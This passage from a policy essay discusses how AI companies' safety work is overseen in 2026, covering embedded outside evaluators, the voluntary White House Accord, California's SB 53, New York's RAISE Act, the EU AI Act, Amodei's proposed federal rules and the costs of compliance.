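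A common objection to any cap is that Chinese developers would catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. It concludes that limits on compute would shrink American companies' lead but probably not eliminate it. Slower American progress would also leave Chinese developers with less to copy.

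### Evaluators inside the companies

Figures can't show whether a safety team is doing useful work. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, describes the idea as giving groups such as METR ongoing, employee-like access to a company's systems, training processes and safety practices. Anthropic already publishes long reports on its models, but Amodei has admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

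By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and OpenAI had named its first four groups. Both programmes are too new for anyone to judge how much protection they provide.

Evaluators need access to more than the finished model. Someone who tests a model just before its release can't tell that the company's own testers lost a third of their chips in March, but someone who attends planning meetings might. The work OpenAI has announced for its evaluators could reveal a weaker check, but not necessarily a smaller budget. Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them, and OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers may have made some of their colleagues more careful about what they say.

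An evaluator's independence depends partly on who pays it. If an evaluation group costs $8 million a year to run and gets $4 million of that from one AI company, a harsh report could put half its income at risk. Companies could instead pay into a common fund, and a third party could assign the evaluators. But even an evaluator that the company doesn't pay needs the company to grant it access, and might soften a report to keep that access.

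Evaluators also need the right to publish, without the kind of veto that Anthropic held over METR's review of its risk report. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that a separate METR study, which Anthropic helped with, found the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. This is modest evidence that an outside group can work closely with a company and still publish something unwelcome. Evaluators would be in a stronger position with a contract guaranteeing publication, with exceptions only for matters such as security flaws and personal data.

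### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The dates below come from a White House statement of 3 December, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

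| Layer | Commitment | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, and make sure they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
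| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls, receive reports and make sure that the company fixes problems | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

None of the four commitments specifies an amount of money, staff or compute. A company could form its internal team by giving existing staff new titles, and it would choose its own auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could both pass an audit after very different amounts of scrutiny.

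The Accord could still make some cuts harder. A company that has announced an internal team and a contract with an auditor would attract attention if it dropped either, but much less if it kept both and halved their hours.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the Accord but argued that one company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. The Accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops.

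### What binding laws require

Some laws already bind the leading companies, although none sets the share of compute or money they must spend on safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

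SB 53 also penalises a company that doesn't follow its own framework. Companies can choose not to promise a minimum level of safety work, but if Anthropic promised in its framework to use at least 10% of its research compute for safety, that promise would become enforceable. Anthropic could later remove it, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which would make it harder to drop the promise quietly.

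Amendments made New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, more similar to California's law. The New York act has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, at 72 hours.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring a company whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks. The company must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The closest thing to a spending rule is a code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to give the people who manage these risks appropriate staff, money and computing power, but the code doesn't specify amounts.

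| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spending** | No amount | No amount | No amount, though the code asks for appropriate resources |
| **Procedure** | Write and follow a safety framework | Write and follow a safety framework | Evaluate models and assess risks |
| **Disclosure** | Framework, model reports and incidents | Framework and incidents | Technical documents and incidents, mostly to regulators |
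| **Result** | No set level of safety | No set level of safety | Reduce systemic risks, with no numerical limit |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are tiny for the biggest companies. Anthropic earned $1 million about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. In the earlier one-company model, a firm that was short of cash saved $14 million by cutting its safety budget. Even a guaranteed fine of $1 million wouldn't have changed its decision, although a lawsuit or bad publicity might have.

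The European fine is large enough to matter. The limit depends on the previous year's revenue. Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion would allow a fine of up to about $138 million in 2026, and its revenue from the first half of 2026 alone would raise the 2027 limit to at least $489 million. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost more than the fine. But regulators would first have to show that the company broke a duty, and spending less on safety isn't a breach in itself.

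### Amodei's proposed rules

Amodei's second essay outlines a federal law that would add to these duties. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block them. The law would also require embedded evaluators, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company used a powerful new model to improve its successors, and safeguards that keep pace with capabilities.

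The waiting period would protect testing time, which safety budgets don't record. In the earlier example, testers took two months on average to find a dangerous capability. They would have about a 21% chance of finding it within 14 days, 63% within 60 days and 77% within 90. These figures assume that testing continues throughout the waiting period, but a company could obey the rule by delaying the model's release and giving its testers other work.

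Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait. Tech Trenches points out that alignment, security and safety work are exempt, and that the company itself decides what counts as exempt work and what counts as capability work. The exemption is sensible, since safety researchers need access to new models, but it makes the wait hard for an outsider to check.

Anthropic is also moving technical staff into safety work. InfoCom reports that dozens have already switched to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others will follow. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that more than 100 have already moved. Either way, the transfers increase safety resources, but Anthropic can reverse them at any time, and its transfers in April were mostly temporary.

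Under the essay's proposal, existing liability would stay in place, so a company could still have to pay for harm after following every rule. Mowshowitz thinks liability is vital but not enough on its own, because companies' incentives don't line up with safety. The one-company model shows why liability matters. A company facing a $1 billion loss spends $32 million on checks. If obeying the law removed that liability and left only a possible fine of $1 million, the company would spend nothing beyond what the law demanded.

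Critics want much stricter rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. A ban would end the competition between safety and capability budgets for those systems, but today's models would still need testing and monitoring.

### What compliance costs, and who pays

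Complying with any rule uses some of the time and money the rule is meant to protect. Suppose a company hires five people at $400,000 each to write reports and answer regulators. That $2 million a year would be 0.4% of revenue for a company just over California's $500 million threshold, but only about 0.006% for Anthropic, at its rate of revenue in the first half of 2026. Technical staff time could cost more than the lawyers. If the company instead moved five people from its testing team to do this work, the law would weaken its safety checks.

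This is also a reason not to judge companies by the length of their reports. Ball, who regularly grades companies' documents, argues that page count does not measure completeness. If a regulator asks for 200 pages, a company will probably supply them, but it may describe its old tests at length instead of building better ones. Regulators in California, New York and the EU could reduce the reporting burden by accepting the same report. They could also ask for results that testers themselves can use, such as how many planted failures each check missed.

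Delay could hurt small developers more than paperwork would. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. In *OPEC for Tokens?*, divergentcompute calls a 30-day review a "rounding error" for a large company with a Washington office but a barrier for a small one. A start-up with six months of cash would spend a sixth of it waiting.

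SB 53's revenue threshold exempts most small companies from the law's main duties, which answers this objection well if small companies pose less danger. A small company with a very capable model would be an exception. Clear thresholds help in any case. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticises the White House for keeping its framework secret and recommends publishing the capability levels that trigger a review. Export rules have long set public limits on things such as processor speed while keeping the government's assessment methods classified.

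Fist, Khan and colleagues propose in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a new rule should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous. They also warn against creating a regulator that somebody could misuse, or putting cautious companies at a disadvantage. Compute disclosure meets these standards fairly well if every leading company has to take part, since it would also help customers and investors. If only one company published its figures, its competitors could learn where it was investing without revealing anything in return.

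Companies that try to solve this problem together run into antitrust law. Holland & Knight warns that agreements among rivals to slow down could count as restricting output or innovation under the Sherman Act, and that existing exemptions provide only partial protection. A promise to use the same definition of safety compute should be easier to defend than a shared 15% cap on capability research, because it doesn't limit what anyone produces, but exchanging confidential plans to negotiate it could still create antitrust risk. A company can also limit its own research without an agreement. Holland & Knight recommends involving the government and possibly creating new legal exemptions. If Congress set the safety minimum or the research cap itself, companies could follow it without making a deal with each other.
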